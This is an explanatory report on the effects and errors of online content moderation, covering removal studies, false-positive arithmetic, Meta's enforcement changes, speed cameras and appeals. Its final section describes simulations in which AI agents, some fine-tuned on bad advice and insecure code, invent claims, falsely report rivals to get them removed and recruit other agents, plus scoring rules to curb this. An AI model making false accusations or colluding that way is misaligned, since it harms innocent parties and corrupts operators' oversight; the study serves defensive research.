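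People who break a rule in anger often calm down on their own, so their behaviour might improve even if nobody removed the comment. Srinivasan and colleagues separated the two effects by using the moderators' delays, which exceeded two hours in about 40 percent of cases. Suppose Ann and Ben each post an insult at noon. A moderator removes Ann's at 2.00 and Ben's at 2.30, and both comment again at 1.00 and at 2.10. If both behave better at 2.10 than at 1.00, they have probably calmed down, but if only Ann does, the removal is the likely reason, because Ben's insult is still up.

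The researchers matched 775 pairs of people who commented in other discussions and 1,139 pairs who commented in the same discussion. In both groups, removal reduced violations in the next comment. It had no demonstrable effect on swearing, on the votes people received or on how often they changed someone's mind.

A simpler before-and-after comparison of 2,752 removals showed much better results. After a removal, people swore less, commented more often and won more arguments. But their violations had been rising before the removal, much as violence had risen in New York's worst precincts before it fell. Some improvement was therefore likely anyway, so a community that judged its moderators by this comparison alone would give them too much credit.

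Srinivasan and colleagues could examine only one comment before the removal and one after, and only for people active enough to post during the delay. People who had lost a comment also left the community somewhat more often than others, even after the researchers adjusted for prior activity. Nobody knows whether those who left would have become good members. The study's evidence of better behaviour therefore comes from people who stayed in an unusually well-run community.

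### Bots and people on Reddit

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, compared removals by software with removals by people. They collected 11.8 million removals on Reddit from 2021 to 2025, each with a message telling a named user what had happened. They classified the senders by username, counting accounts with "bot" or "auto" in the name as bots, those with "modteam" as team accounts shared by several moderators, and all others as individual people.

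They inferred each user's reaction from what he or she posted next. Their measure of withdrawal, which they call self-censorship, starts from this quantity:

log(posts after ÷ (posts before + 1))

A further formula turns it into a probability. Someone who goes from nine posts to one has a 66 percent probability of having withdrawn. Someone who goes from nine to ten still has a probability of about 6.5 percent, so the measure never falls to zero for people who carry on as usual. Resistance depends on the share of a user's later posts that moderators also removed. Compliance is what remains:

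(1 − withdrawal) × (1 − resistance)

A compliant user, then, is anyone who keeps posting at something like the old rate and rarely loses another post.

Average compliance was 0.045 higher after removals by bots than after removals by individual moderators, and 0.078 higher than after removals by team accounts. Withdrawal after bot removals was lower by 0.072 and 0.085 respectively, while resistance barely differed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's decision less personally because it looks like a rule being applied routinely. They think a team account discourages people most because there seems to be nobody to appeal to.

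The bots also had easier cases. About 5.6 million of their 10.2 million removals concerned the user's account, which might be too new or have too little "karma", the points Reddit users earn from one another's votes. A newcomer who waits a week and posts again counts as compliant, though she had done nothing wrong. Account-related removals made up only about 18 percent of removals by team accounts and 15 percent of those by individuals.

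Zhou and colleagues also compared bots and people within each type of violation. The bots' advantage persisted and was largest for harmful or illegal content. This makes it less likely that account problems explain the whole result, but the cases probably still differ, with bots removing posts that contain an obvious forbidden phrase and people handling ambiguous posts and persistent offenders. Zhou and colleagues did not randomly assign removals to bots and people, and they counted bots with unusual names as people. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that removal by software does not drive away more people than removal by humans, and weaker evidence that software does better.

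Average compliance also varied with the type of violation. It was 0.88 after formatting violations, such as a badly worded title, and 0.77 after harmful or illegal content. Zhou and colleagues concluded that moderators can stop people who post harmful material but cannot easily reform them with a well-written message.

They also report that messages which work for routine violations can backfire for serious ones, but their figures support a narrower conclusion. Long messages were associated with more resistance even in account cases (an estimated effect of 0.19), and with much more in cases of harmful content (0.90). The pattern was similar for messages that addressed the user directly in a positive tone (0.31 and 0.71). Only messages that reasoned step by step were associated with more resistance in some cases (account) and less in others (formatting). Moderators may also write more to users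 who are already being difficult, in which case the resistance would explain the longer messages.

### Explanations, posted rules and prompts

A review by Grüning and Kamin (2025), *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety*, describes an earlier study of millions of Reddit posts. People who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have a later post removed. Longer explanations had a larger effect, and it made no difference whether a moderator or a bot sent them. Both findings are hard to reconcile with those of Zhou and colleagues. The earlier study compared people who received an explanation with people who received none, while everyone in Zhou and colleagues' study received a message. Any explanation may be better than none, and the bots' apparent advantage may come from the cases they handle.

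Randomised experiments avoid this problem, and several have tested ways of telling people the rules. Grüning and Kamin report that Facebook users who saw a reminder of the rules after a suspension followed them better. In Reddit's science community, listing the rules at the top of a discussion made newcomers more likely to follow them and more willing to post. On Nextdoor, showing people a single screen of guidelines as they entered a group reduced the number of comments that others reported.

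Prompts appear after someone writes a comment but before they post it. OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for other websites, asked people whose drafts contained harmful language to reconsider, and civil comments rose by 12.5 percent. A similar prompt on Twitter led to 6 percent fewer offensive tweets. According to Grüning and Katsaros, users who saw the Twitter prompt also wrote fewer offensive tweets afterward.

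Grüning and Kamin help lead a network that promotes such designs. They drew their examples from the network's library, which accepts only designs with public evidence of success, so their review shows that rules and prompts can work but not how often they fail.

*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial run with Reddit, which employed two of the researchers. Moderators in 33 communities wrote rules that a tool checked while people drafted posts. AskReddit, for example, requires every title to end with a question mark, and the tool can display a message and block the post until it does. Over 63 days, the researchers randomly assigned 97,616 people to draft posts with or without the tool.

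People with the tool submitted 13 percent fewer posts, but 5.8 percent more of their posts were still up after 72 hours. Reddit's Automod bot removed about 35 percent fewer of their posts, and other users reported 9 percent fewer. Their posts also attracted more comments and votes. The number of posts that human moderators removed did not change significantly. This suggests that the tool reduced violations that software can detect by matching text, but had little effect on those that take judgement to identify. People who had used the tool were no more active in their communities afterwards.

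This trial comes closer than any other platform study to community problem-solving, because it changed the conditions in which people broke the rule without punishing anyone. It also resembles New Haven's instruction that officers explain the rules before they write tickets. But leaving out a question mark is an even more minor offense than public drinking, and the trial did not test whether people who learn to format a title also become less likely to threaten someone.

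### Whether people think automated moderators are fair

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues argue in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) that even the best process cannot be effective if users reject its authority. Tyler's theory implies the same, which might seem to count against software because it cannot listen to anyone.

In *Common sense or censorship*, Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal a case in which a moderator deleted profanity or hate speech. The moderator was either a person or an algorithm, and gave no reason, a link to the community guidelines or a specific explanation. People objected to the algorithm less than the researchers had expected, and considered it more transparent than the human, especially when neither gave a reason. Perhaps people assume that software applies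 a fixed rule, but suspect that an unexplained human decision is personal.

The link to the guidelines made people trust the moderator less and think the outcome less fair. Many platforms' notices provide little more than such a link. A user who has to search a long document for the rule she broke gets much less of an explanation than a passenger does when an officer tells him to take his feet off the seat.

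Whether people see a moderation decision as legitimate may also depend mostly on whether they agree with it. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate?* reports an experiment with 607 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan. The experiment varied who made the decision, whether users could contest it and whether the outcome matched what they wanted. Of the three, getting the outcome they wanted raised perceived legitimacy most consistently in both countries.

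The Twitter survey points the other way. Among people whose tweets Twitter had removed, a sense of overall fairness was more closely linked to how they judged the process, such as whether it was transparent and respectful, than to whether they agreed with the decision. The TikTok users had nothing at stake, and people who have lost a tweet may care more about how the platform treated them. But the survey asked about the process and fairness at the same time, and people who were still angry may have given low marks to both.

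Katsaros and colleagues also checked Twitter's logs and found that the people who felt more fairly treated broke fewer rules in the following 90 days, controlling for violations in the previous six months. The link was weak, with a coefficient of −0.05. If that is standardised, as the notation suggests, someone whose sense of fairness was one standard deviation above the average had only about a twentieth of a standard deviation fewer violations.

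The New York survey of young men found a much larger gap in offending between those who saw the police as legitimate and those who did not. But the small Twitter estimate is probably the better guide to how much perceived fairness matters on a platform, because Twitter's logs record later behaviour and a single interview cannot. Even the Twitter estimate may be too high, because people who cared more about free speech were more likely to break the rules again and those who cared more about safety were less likely to. Some of the difference may therefore come from attitudes people held before Twitter removed anything. Nagin and Telep made the same objection to research on the police.

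### People who leave, and harm offline

When police tackled disorder in one place, crime usually fell nearby too. The evidence on platform bans is less reassuring. After Reddit banned several hateful communities in 2015, members who stayed on the site cut their use of hate speech by at least 80 percent, according to a study that Srinivasan and colleagues cite. But other research found that far-right groups on the messaging service Telegram grew very rapidly at about the time larger platforms banned far-right figures. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies in which many users left or became less toxic after bans, while smaller groups temporarily became more toxic.

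These bans were far harsher than deleting a comment, and some of the growth on Telegram might have happened anyway. But they show why a platform's own figures can make its moderation look more effective than it is. Reddit's figures do not include what former users write on Telegram, whereas a city's crime figures include robberies anywhere in the city.

None of the studies of deletions, explanations or prompts measured assaults, stalking or other serious harm offline. The nearest evidence comes from Germany, where the NetzDG law required large platforms to remove illegal posts quickly. Grüning and Katsaros cite a 2024 study that linked the law to fewer hateful posts and fewer hate crimes. If the law caused the drop in hate crimes, online enforcement can reduce violence on the street. But NetzDG targeted posts that were already crimes, so it is more like arresting people for serious offences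 than ticketing them for minor ones.

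## Errors when every post is checked

Most people in the platform studies had broken a rule, but an automated moderator also deletes posts that break none. Even if it rarely misjudges a post, it can make many of these mistakes because almost all posts follow the rules.

### Why rare violations produce many false positives

Suppose users write 100 million posts and 1 percent of them break a rule. A detector that catches 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of compliant posts would flag 950,000 of the 1 million violations and 990,000 of the 99 million compliant posts. Slightly more than half of its flags would be wrong.

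Violations can be much rarer in practice. At the end of 2024, Meta estimated the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook at 0.06 to 0.07 percent. If 0.07 percent of the 100 million posts break a rule, the same detector correctly flags 66,500 posts and wrongly flags 999,300, so only about 6 percent of its flags are right.

Engineers call the share of flags that are right the precision of a detector. If *p* is the share of posts that break the rule, *s* the share of violations that the detector catches and *f* the share of compliant posts that it wrongly flags, then:

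precision = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

With *p* at 0.07 percent, a detector that still caught 95 percent of violations would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 13,500 compliant posts, instead of one in 100, to reach 90 percent precision.

An operator who cannot build such a detector can require more certainty before acting. Suppose a higher threshold cuts wrongful flags to 0.01 percent of compliant posts but catches only half of the violations. The detector then flags 35,000 posts correctly and about 10,000 wrongly, a precision of 78 percent, and the other 35,000 violations stay up.

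The operator could instead check only the posts that users report. If one reported post in ten breaks a rule, then among 100,000 reported posts the original detector flags 9,500 violations and 900 compliant posts, for a precision of 91 percent. Police rely on complaints for a similar reason, since an officer who answers a call about a noisy party is much more likely to find one than an officer who knocks on every door. But relying on reports misses every violation that nobody reports, and people can falsely report one another, as AI agents can in simulations.

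### How wrongful strikes add up

Many platforms record a strike against an account for each violation and increase the penalty as strikes accumulate. If a platform wrongly penalises 0.1 percent of compliant posts, a user who writes 1,000 such posts a year has about a 63 percent chance of at least one wrongful strike (1 − 0.999^1,000) and about a 26 percent chance of two or more.

The average risk is probably lower on Meta's platforms. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta wrongly removed more than 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, according to Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. Meta says users produced hundreds of billions of items that quarter. If the total was 200 billion, Meta wrongly removed about 0.026 percent, and a user with 1,000 posts a year would have a 23 percent chance of at least one wrongful removal, though not every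 removal brings a strike.

The harm from a wrongful strike depends on the penalty. Under Meta's *Restricting accounts* (2024), the first strike on Facebook usually brings only a warning, and the second to sixth bring temporary limits on particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh strike brings a one-day ban on posting, and the bans lengthen to 30 days at the tenth. Strikes expire after a year, according to Meta's *Counting strikes* (2025). This is more lenient than the system that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied, in which a second recent violation could bring a one-day ban. Meta explained the change by saying that waiting until the seventh strike gave "well-intentioned people the guidance they need" and still removed bad actors, according to Silicon Republic.

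If the error rate is 0.1 percent, the user with 1,000 posts has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of seven or more wrongful strikes in a year, so the lenient schedule protects her well. But Meta's published rules are inconsistent. Under *Disabling accounts* (2025), five strikes can lead to a 30-day restriction or the loss of the account, and her chance of five or more wrongful strikes is about 1 in 270.

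These calculations assume that errors are independent, so a mistake about one post does not make a mistake about the same user's next post more likely. Software errors are often not independent, because software tends to misread the same phrase or kind of joke every time. Suppose half of the users face an error rate of 0.2 percent and the other half face none. The average is still 0.1 percent, and the share of users with at least one wrongful strike drops from 63 to 43 percent. But the share with seven or more rises from 1 in 12,000 to about 1 in 440. In an extreme case, 1 percent of users have a tenth of their posts wrongly penalised, which gives them about 100 wrongful strikes each, and the other users have none.

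A faulty update can also wrongly delete many old posts at once. Meta may count several removals as a single strike if it did not notify the user after each one. This limits the damage from such an update, but it does not help someone whose posts the software misreads every week.

### Meta stops scanning for minor violations

In January 2025 Meta began relying more on users' reports to find less severe violations, because of the number of mistakes it was making. It kept searching automatically for illegal content and severe violations. Meta had removed millions of items every day in December 2024, and its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been wrong, excluding large spam attacks. The company switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several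 reviews before a removal.

Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million items for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018. Spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter. Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half over the same period. Users also appealed less often, and Meta restored fewer posts.

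Meta's mistakes could have halved because it removed fewer posts, even if it became no more accurate. If 15 percent of removals are wrong, 10 million removals include 1.5 million mistakes, and 5 million include 750,000. SMEX (2025), a digital rights organisation, made this objection, and Engadget noted that Meta had not explained how it calculated the reduction. Even without better accuracy, fewer people had their posts wrongly removed.

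Meta's later reports give more detail about accuracy. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75 percent "on a weekly basis". *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures for precision, more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reported that the rate of mistakes stayed about the same in the last quarter of 2025, apart from a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram by the middle of 2026.

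Meta estimates precision by having people label a sample of removed items. Meta's *Precision* (2025) acknowledges that these labellers make mistakes and that the figure does not yet cover every kind of enforcement. The figure also leaves out violations that Meta missed. For those, Meta reports prevalence, which it estimates from a separate sample of content. The table shows the changes in prevalence that Meta chose to highlight.

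| Period | Change in prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | Nudity down on both platforms; violent content up on Instagram | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| First quarter of 2025 | On Facebook, bullying up from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, violent content up from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% | A spike in bullying in March; more sharing of violent content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
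| Second quarter of 2025 | Violent content up on Facebook; nudity apparently up on Instagram | The effort to reduce mistakes; better measurement of nudity |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Nudity and violent content up on both platforms; bullying up on Facebook | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Last quarter of 2025 | Violent content on Facebook down from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%; nudity on Instagram up from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% | Adjustments to automatic detection; changes in labelling |
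| First half of 2026 | Nudity on Facebook down from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%; violent content up to 0.20–0.21% on Facebook and 0.14–0.15% on Instagram | Language models that closed gaps in enforcement; real-world events |

Each report describes prevalence as stable in most areas, and the rise in bullying was small, about one extra view in every 10,000. But the measured prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook roughly tripled, from 0.06–0.07 percent at the end of 2024 to 0.20–0.21 percent in mid-2026. Some of that increase comes from new ways of labelling samples and from events in the news, so the enforcement change cannot explain all of it. Still, Meta attributed part of the increase in early 2025 to its attempts to make fewer mistakes.

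SMEX argued that the figures from before and after January 2025 are not comparable, because Meta had also loosened its rules. A post that no longer counts as a violation disappears from the prevalence figure even if just as many people see it. This objection is strong for hateful conduct, where Meta rewrote the policy to allow some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people. SMEX also thought that less scanning would by itself lower the reported prevalence. That is less convincing, because Meta estimates prevalence from samples, not from what its detectors find.

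Relying on reports also gives more work to the targets of bullying, since Meta acts on some kinds of bullying only if the target reports it. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, proposed letting users nominate someone to report on their behalf. Meta replied that this would be technically difficult and open to abuse, and at the end of 2025 it was still considering the idea.

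### Whether threats increased

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that enforcement could stop in 97 percent of key areas. It later looked for more serious harm in nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress, comparing the six months before the change with the six months after. Violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026).

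This is the closest thing to a test of whether a platform's pullback on minor rules leads to serious harm. The evidence is suggestive, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. A new president took office in the same month, and politicians may have received more threats everywhere. The threats also broke a severe rule that Meta said it would continue to enforce automatically. So even if Meta's policy caused the increase, the reason could be weaker detection of threats rather than insults leading to threats.

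The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, counted a nearly fivefold increase in antisemitic comments on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress. But according to The Jerusalem Post, the study covered January 1 to April 7, 2025, which includes less than a week before Meta announced the change.

Some critics of the new rules still liked the move away from automation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, strongly condemned the loosening of protections for transgender people but called the plans to reduce mistakes and add staff for appeals positive in theory. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* objected that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and had not published any prior review of their effect on human rights.

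Better detectors would make the choice easier. Meta credits language models with the fall in nudity on Facebook in 2026, and precision did not fall. Constantin reports that a spokesman told the *New York Times* that the new tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations. Those gains are modest, and checking more posts could outweigh the drop in mistakes. If staff wrongly remove 100 posts and the tools would wrongly remove 87, a company that used the savings to check twice as many posts would wrongly remove about 174.

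### Cameras on roads and buses

Traffic cameras are the most familiar form of automated enforcement offline, and their effect on serious harm is much better established. A 2010 Cochrane review by Cecilia Wilson and colleagues combined 35 studies of speed cameras. Crashes near the cameras fell by 8 to 49 percent, and crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 11 to 44 percent, though the reviewers judged the studies to be of moderate quality at best. A later study of British cameras by the economist Cheng Keat Tang also found large reductions, but only near each camera, with signs of more collisions further away.

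Speed cameras have two advantages over an automated moderator. First, speeding is common, so a smaller share of flags are false. If 20 percent of passing drivers are speeding, 96 percent of flags from the detector in the first example would be correct. Second, speeding makes a crash more likely and more severe, whereas an insult may never lead to a threat. The success of speed cameras is therefore good evidence that people respond to automatic penalties, but weak evidence that enforcing a minor rule prevents a different, more serious offence.

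Automated enforcement can make many errors even when it measures something as simple as speed. An audit of Baltimore's speed cameras, later obtained by the *Baltimore Sun*, estimated that more than 10 percent of the tickets issued in 2012 were mistaken, or about 70,000. One driver got a speeding ticket for a car that was stopped at a red light.

New York has put cameras on its buses to catch drivers who block bus lanes and stops. Fines start at $50 and rise to $250 for repeat offenders. The city's transit authority reports that buses on routes with cameras run about 5 percent faster and have 20 percent fewer collisions, based on its own before-and-after figures. In 2024 officials acknowledged that the system had wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles, even though city employees review the evidence before a ticket goes out. These errors are correlated. If the system has the wrong parking rules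 for one block, it will ticket everyone who parks there, and the same driver may get a ticket every morning, each with a larger fine.

In 2022 *ProPublica* analysed millions of tickets from Chicago's speed and red-light cameras and found that households in majority-black and majority-Hispanic postcodes had received them at about twice the rate of households in white areas. The cameras ticket drivers regardless of race, but roads differ between areas, and wide roads with fast traffic produce more tickets than narrow ones. Rose found a similar gap under evenly applied probation rules in North Carolina.

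Chicago charges $35 for the smallest speeding violation and doubles the fine if the driver does not pay in time, so the poorest drivers are the most likely to pay double. Researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago estimated that the city's speed cameras reduced fatal and severe crashes by about 12 percent. Removing the cameras would end the unequal fines but could lead to more deaths, perhaps in the neighbourhoods where the fines are hardest to pay. A city could keep the cameras and either redesign the roads, which is the problem-solving approach, or scale the fines to income.

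### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

Chicago's cameras may ticket one group more often because its members drive on faster roads. A language classifier can penalise one group more often for posts that break no rule, which is worse.

In 2019 the computer scientist Maarten Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on widely used collections of tweets that people had labelled offensive or harmless. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The bias came partly from the labels, since people were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers prompted them to think about the author's dialect.

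Newer models still make these errors. In 2024 Rebecca Dorn and colleagues tested five language models on sentences in which LGBTQ people use slurs about their own group without meaning any harm. The models often flagged these sentences as harmful, and did worst when the text suggested that the author belonged to the group. Because the sentences were built from templates, the test does not measure how often platforms delete such language. EFF (2025) cited reports that Meta's automated systems had been heavily censoring LGBTQ content by mistake.

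Unequal error rates matter more when penalties increase with repeated strikes. Suppose two people each write 1,000 compliant posts a year, and the software wrongly penalises 0.1 percent of one person's posts and 0.2 percent of the other's because of her dialect. Their chances of at least one wrongful strike are 63 and 86 percent. But their chances of three or more, the point where penalties start to build, are 8 and 32 percent, so doubling the error rate quadruples the risk of reaching that point.

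Meta's worldwide precision of about 91 percent cannot reveal such a gap, because the average can be high even if precision is low for one language or dialect. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to publish the accuracy of its hate speech enforcement in a way that allows comparison between languages or regions. At the end of 2025, Meta said it had launched a first version of a new system for measuring precision and would keep improving it. It listed the recommendation as still in progress.

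### What appeals correct

Appeals could in principle repair most of these mistakes, but they help only people who appeal and whose appeal reaches a competent reviewer. If Meta decides on appeal that a post followed the rules, it restores the post and removes the strike. Suppose a platform issues 100 wrongful strikes, 30 recipients appeal, and reviewers recognise the mistake in 80 percent of those cases. Appeals then correct 24 strikes, and the other 76 stay on people's records.

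Reinstatements are a poor measure of how many mistakes a platform makes. TikTok removed 204.5 million videos in the third quarter of 2025, 186.6 million of them through automated detection, and later reinstated 8.95 million, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. That is 4.4 percent of removals. The true error rate could be much higher if many people did not object to wrongful removals.

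Instead of appealing, Meta users with a first violation that is not severe can clear the strike, and any restriction that came with it, by completing a short lesson about the rule. They can do this once in 12 months. According to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025), 7.1 million Facebook users looked at the notice about their violation between January and April 2025, 2.6 million started the lesson and 2.1 million finished it. Nearly half of the Facebook users surveyed afterwards said they had not known the rule, which fits the Twitter survey in which many rule-breakers had meant no harm.

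More than 35 percent said that Meta had misunderstood their post. Some of them were probably wrong, but this suggests that people use the lesson to remove strikes they consider unjust, perhaps because it is quicker and more certain than an appeal. The lesson removes the penalty without establishing whether the platform made a mistake. It is a sensible protection against an isolated error but much less useful to someone whose dialect the software repeatedly misreads, because she can use it only for the first strike.

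The worst errors involve whole accounts. Constantin describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with her husband on Facebook and Instagram and had nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta accused her of breaking its rules on fraud and flagged both accounts for deletion. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not ask for another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Meta's spokesman said older tools had banned the accounts the *New York Times* asked about.

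The Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* (June 2026) upheld the permanent ban of an account that had posted severe threats against a journalist, but raised concerns about due process in how Meta disables accounts generally. Many users had told the Board that they could not appeal, or that decisions seemed automatic even on appeal, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. People with grievances are most likely to write in, so their comments do not show how common the problem is. The Board recommended a better appeals process in which users could explain themselves in writing.

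If the same model, or one trained on the same labels, reviews an appeal, it will probably misclassify the joke again. A person who knows the dialect might understand it, but staff cannot review millions of removals a day. An operator could reserve human reviewers for appeals that affect a user's account. The Oversight Board asked Meta to consider whether appeals should get priority for human review when the original decision led to an account restriction. At the end of 2025, Meta was still assessing how to rank such cases.

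## AI agents that police other agents and report their users

Unlike an automated moderator, which gains nothing by deleting a harmless post, an AI agent that reports a competitor may win the competitor's customers, so it has a reason to make false accusations. Ye and Steinhardt simulated what happens when a platform relies on such agents to report one another.

### Reporting a rival

The experiments use three settings. In the first, between 16 and 64 agents each advertise a product on a social network. Each round, 64 simulated users vote for the post they like best, and an agent's reward is its number of votes. In the second, two chatbots answer the same request, five simulated users each choose the answer they prefer, and the chatbot with more votes earns a point. In the third, 4 to 20 agents fish in a shared lake, and their reward is their catch. The agents' instructions include rules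 for each setting. The chatbots' rules come from OpenAI's usage policies, and the fishing rules come from a United Nations code for responsible fisheries.

The lake is the place that most clearly needs rules. It starts with 3,000 fish and can replace at most 225 a round, so twenty agents could each take about 11 a round indefinitely. But each is allowed to take up to 100, and if they all did, the stock would collapse in the second round of fishing.

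In every simulation, half of the agents were meant to follow the rules and half were potential rule-breakers. Ye and Steinhardt created some of the rule-breakers by fine-tuning (further training) a language model on bad advice and computer code with security holes. None of these examples were about advertising, fishing or reporting. For comparison, they fine-tuned the rule-abiding half on good advice and secure code. They gave the other rule-breakers no extra training, only instructions to win at all costs, which in some versions included a hint or a direct order to misuse the reporting system.

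Suppose sixteen agents are in the fourth round of the advertising game, and agent 7 sells a face cream. It receives its score from the third round, the most popular posts with their authors' numbers, its private messages and a list of removed agents. Agent 12, which sells a rival cream, came first. Each agent then writes out its reasoning and its actions. It must write a new post, and may send one private message and report any number of other agents, once each. Agent 7 reports agent 12 for a deceptive claim that agent 12 never made. The software delivers the messages and then processes the reports. Under the simplest rule, it removes every agent that anyone reported. The simulated users then vote on the remaining agents' posts. Agent 12 earns nothing for the rest of the fifteen rounds, and the software doesn't tell it who accused it.

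If everybody votes, removing one of sixteen agents raises the average score of the others from 4 votes to about 4.3. The gain is small, but an agent loses nothing by making the accusation.

The fine-tuned rule-breakers behaved much like agent 7. They invented product claims and user endorsements despite instructions to follow the rules. In the advertising and chatbot settings, their reports were false much more often than those of the rule-abiding agents. Only the rule-breakers wrote in their reasoning about using reports to eliminate competitors, and a few tried to recruit other agents by private message. As a result, the simple rule removed rule-abiding agents almost as fast as rule-breakers in these two settings.

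In the fishing setting, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate, and the simple rule worked better. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to the incentives for false reporting. An advertiser benefits when any rival disappears, honest or not, but a fisher benefits most from removing the agents that take too many fish. But agents that had only been told to win at all costs falsely reported so many others that the fishing game collapsed within three rounds.

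One result fits this explanation poorly. Removing a rival raises the average score by about 7 percent among 16 advertisers but by less than 2 percent among 64. Agents that weighed the benefit should therefore have filed fewer false reports in the larger group, but the number was about the same. Perhaps even a small benefit was enough because accusing a rival had no downside, or perhaps the models were not sophisticated enough to adjust.

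The simulations also had far more rule-breakers than most real platforms would. With fewer rule-breakers, there would be fewer false accusers, but nearly every agent they accused would be innocent.

### Scoring the accusers

The obvious fix is to check a report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt used a very small language model for this, because a larger one would cost too much on a busy platform. The model read the accused agent's last three rounds of activity and the accuser's reason, and the software removed the accused only if the model found a clear violation. Checking helped in nearly every setting, but a false accuser could try again in the next round, and the platform had to pay for another check each time. In a harsher version, the software removed the accuser whenever the model didn't find a clear violation. This discouraged lying, but it also removed accusers who had made honest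 mistakes and accusers who were right when the model was wrong.

Their better solution gives each agent a reliability score, based on all its past reports:

reliability = (2 + *v*) ÷ (3 + *v* + *f*)

Here *v* is the number of the agent's reports that the checker confirmed and *f* the number it rejected. A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. When one agent accuses another, the software adds the accuser's reliability to a running total for the accused, and checks the accused only once that total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to start a check, but if the accuser has a history of false reports, other agents must also accuse the same agent.

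This score has a loophole. An agent can file two accurate reports for every false one and keep its standing for ever. Ye and Steinhardt closed it by making each false report count for more than the last. The first counts as three bad reports, the second as six, the third as nine:

reliability = (2 + *v*) ÷ (3 + *v* + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*))

Under the second formula, a new agent's score falls from 2/3 to 1/3 after one false report and to 1/6 after two. To get back to its starting score, it needs 6 confirmed reports after one false one, 18 after two and 36 after three. Out of 300 reports, an agent could make only 9 false ones without dropping below its starting score, compared with 100 under the first formula.

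To compare the rules, Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of rule-breakers and the share of rule-abiding agents that each rule removed. A rule scores 1 if it removed both at the same rate, as random removal would. It would score 2 if it always removed rule-breakers at twice the rate of rule-abiding agents. They tested four kinds of rule-breaker in each of the three settings. The table gives the scores for fine-tuned rule-breakers and the lowest score across all twelve combinations.

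| Rule | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Also remove accusers whose reports fail | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Reliability score with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

The escalating score came first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations, and in eight it needed less checking than the rule that checked every report. Removing failed accusers worked best when the instructions openly told agents to abuse the system, but it did worse than a lottery against fine-tuned chatbots. An operator who doesn't know what kind of rule-breaker to expect would therefore do better with the escalating score.

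Small differences in the table mean little. In Ye and Steinhardt's advertising setting, the same escalating rule scored 2.76 with eight simulations and 3.40 with four. The measure also covers only removals, so the experiment tests whether a platform can pick out the right agents. It does not test deterrence, that is, whether the remaining agents broke fewer rules after seeing others disappear.

### First and repeat offenders

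The escalating score resembles Bratton's sequence of warning, summons and arrest, but it applies only to accusers. An agent loses some influence but no reward for its first false report, and the penalty grows with each later one. By contrast, one confirmed violation of an advertising rule removes an agent for the rest of the run. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that future systems could temporarily suspend agents or slow them down instead, which would make mistakes less harmful but also weaken the incentive to comply.

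The checker may be wrong, and that is a better reason for a mild response to an agent's first violation than the Boston study of dropped cases. The study supports a mild response to a first minor offence mainly because a criminal record damages someone's later life, which has no close parallel for software.

Records can also treat honest agents unfairly. Under the escalating formula, the reliability of any agent that keeps making mistakes eventually falls towards zero, even if the mistakes are rare. Suppose an honest agent is wrong in one report out of twenty. After 100 reports it still scores slightly more than 2/3, but after 200 it scores 0.54, and after 400 it scores 0.38. Its error rate has not changed, but the penalty for each new mistake has grown faster than its credit for accurate reports. This hardly matters in a game of fifteen rounds, but on a platform that runs for years it would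 gradually silence the most active honest reporters, unless the operator let old mistakes expire, as Meta does with strikes.

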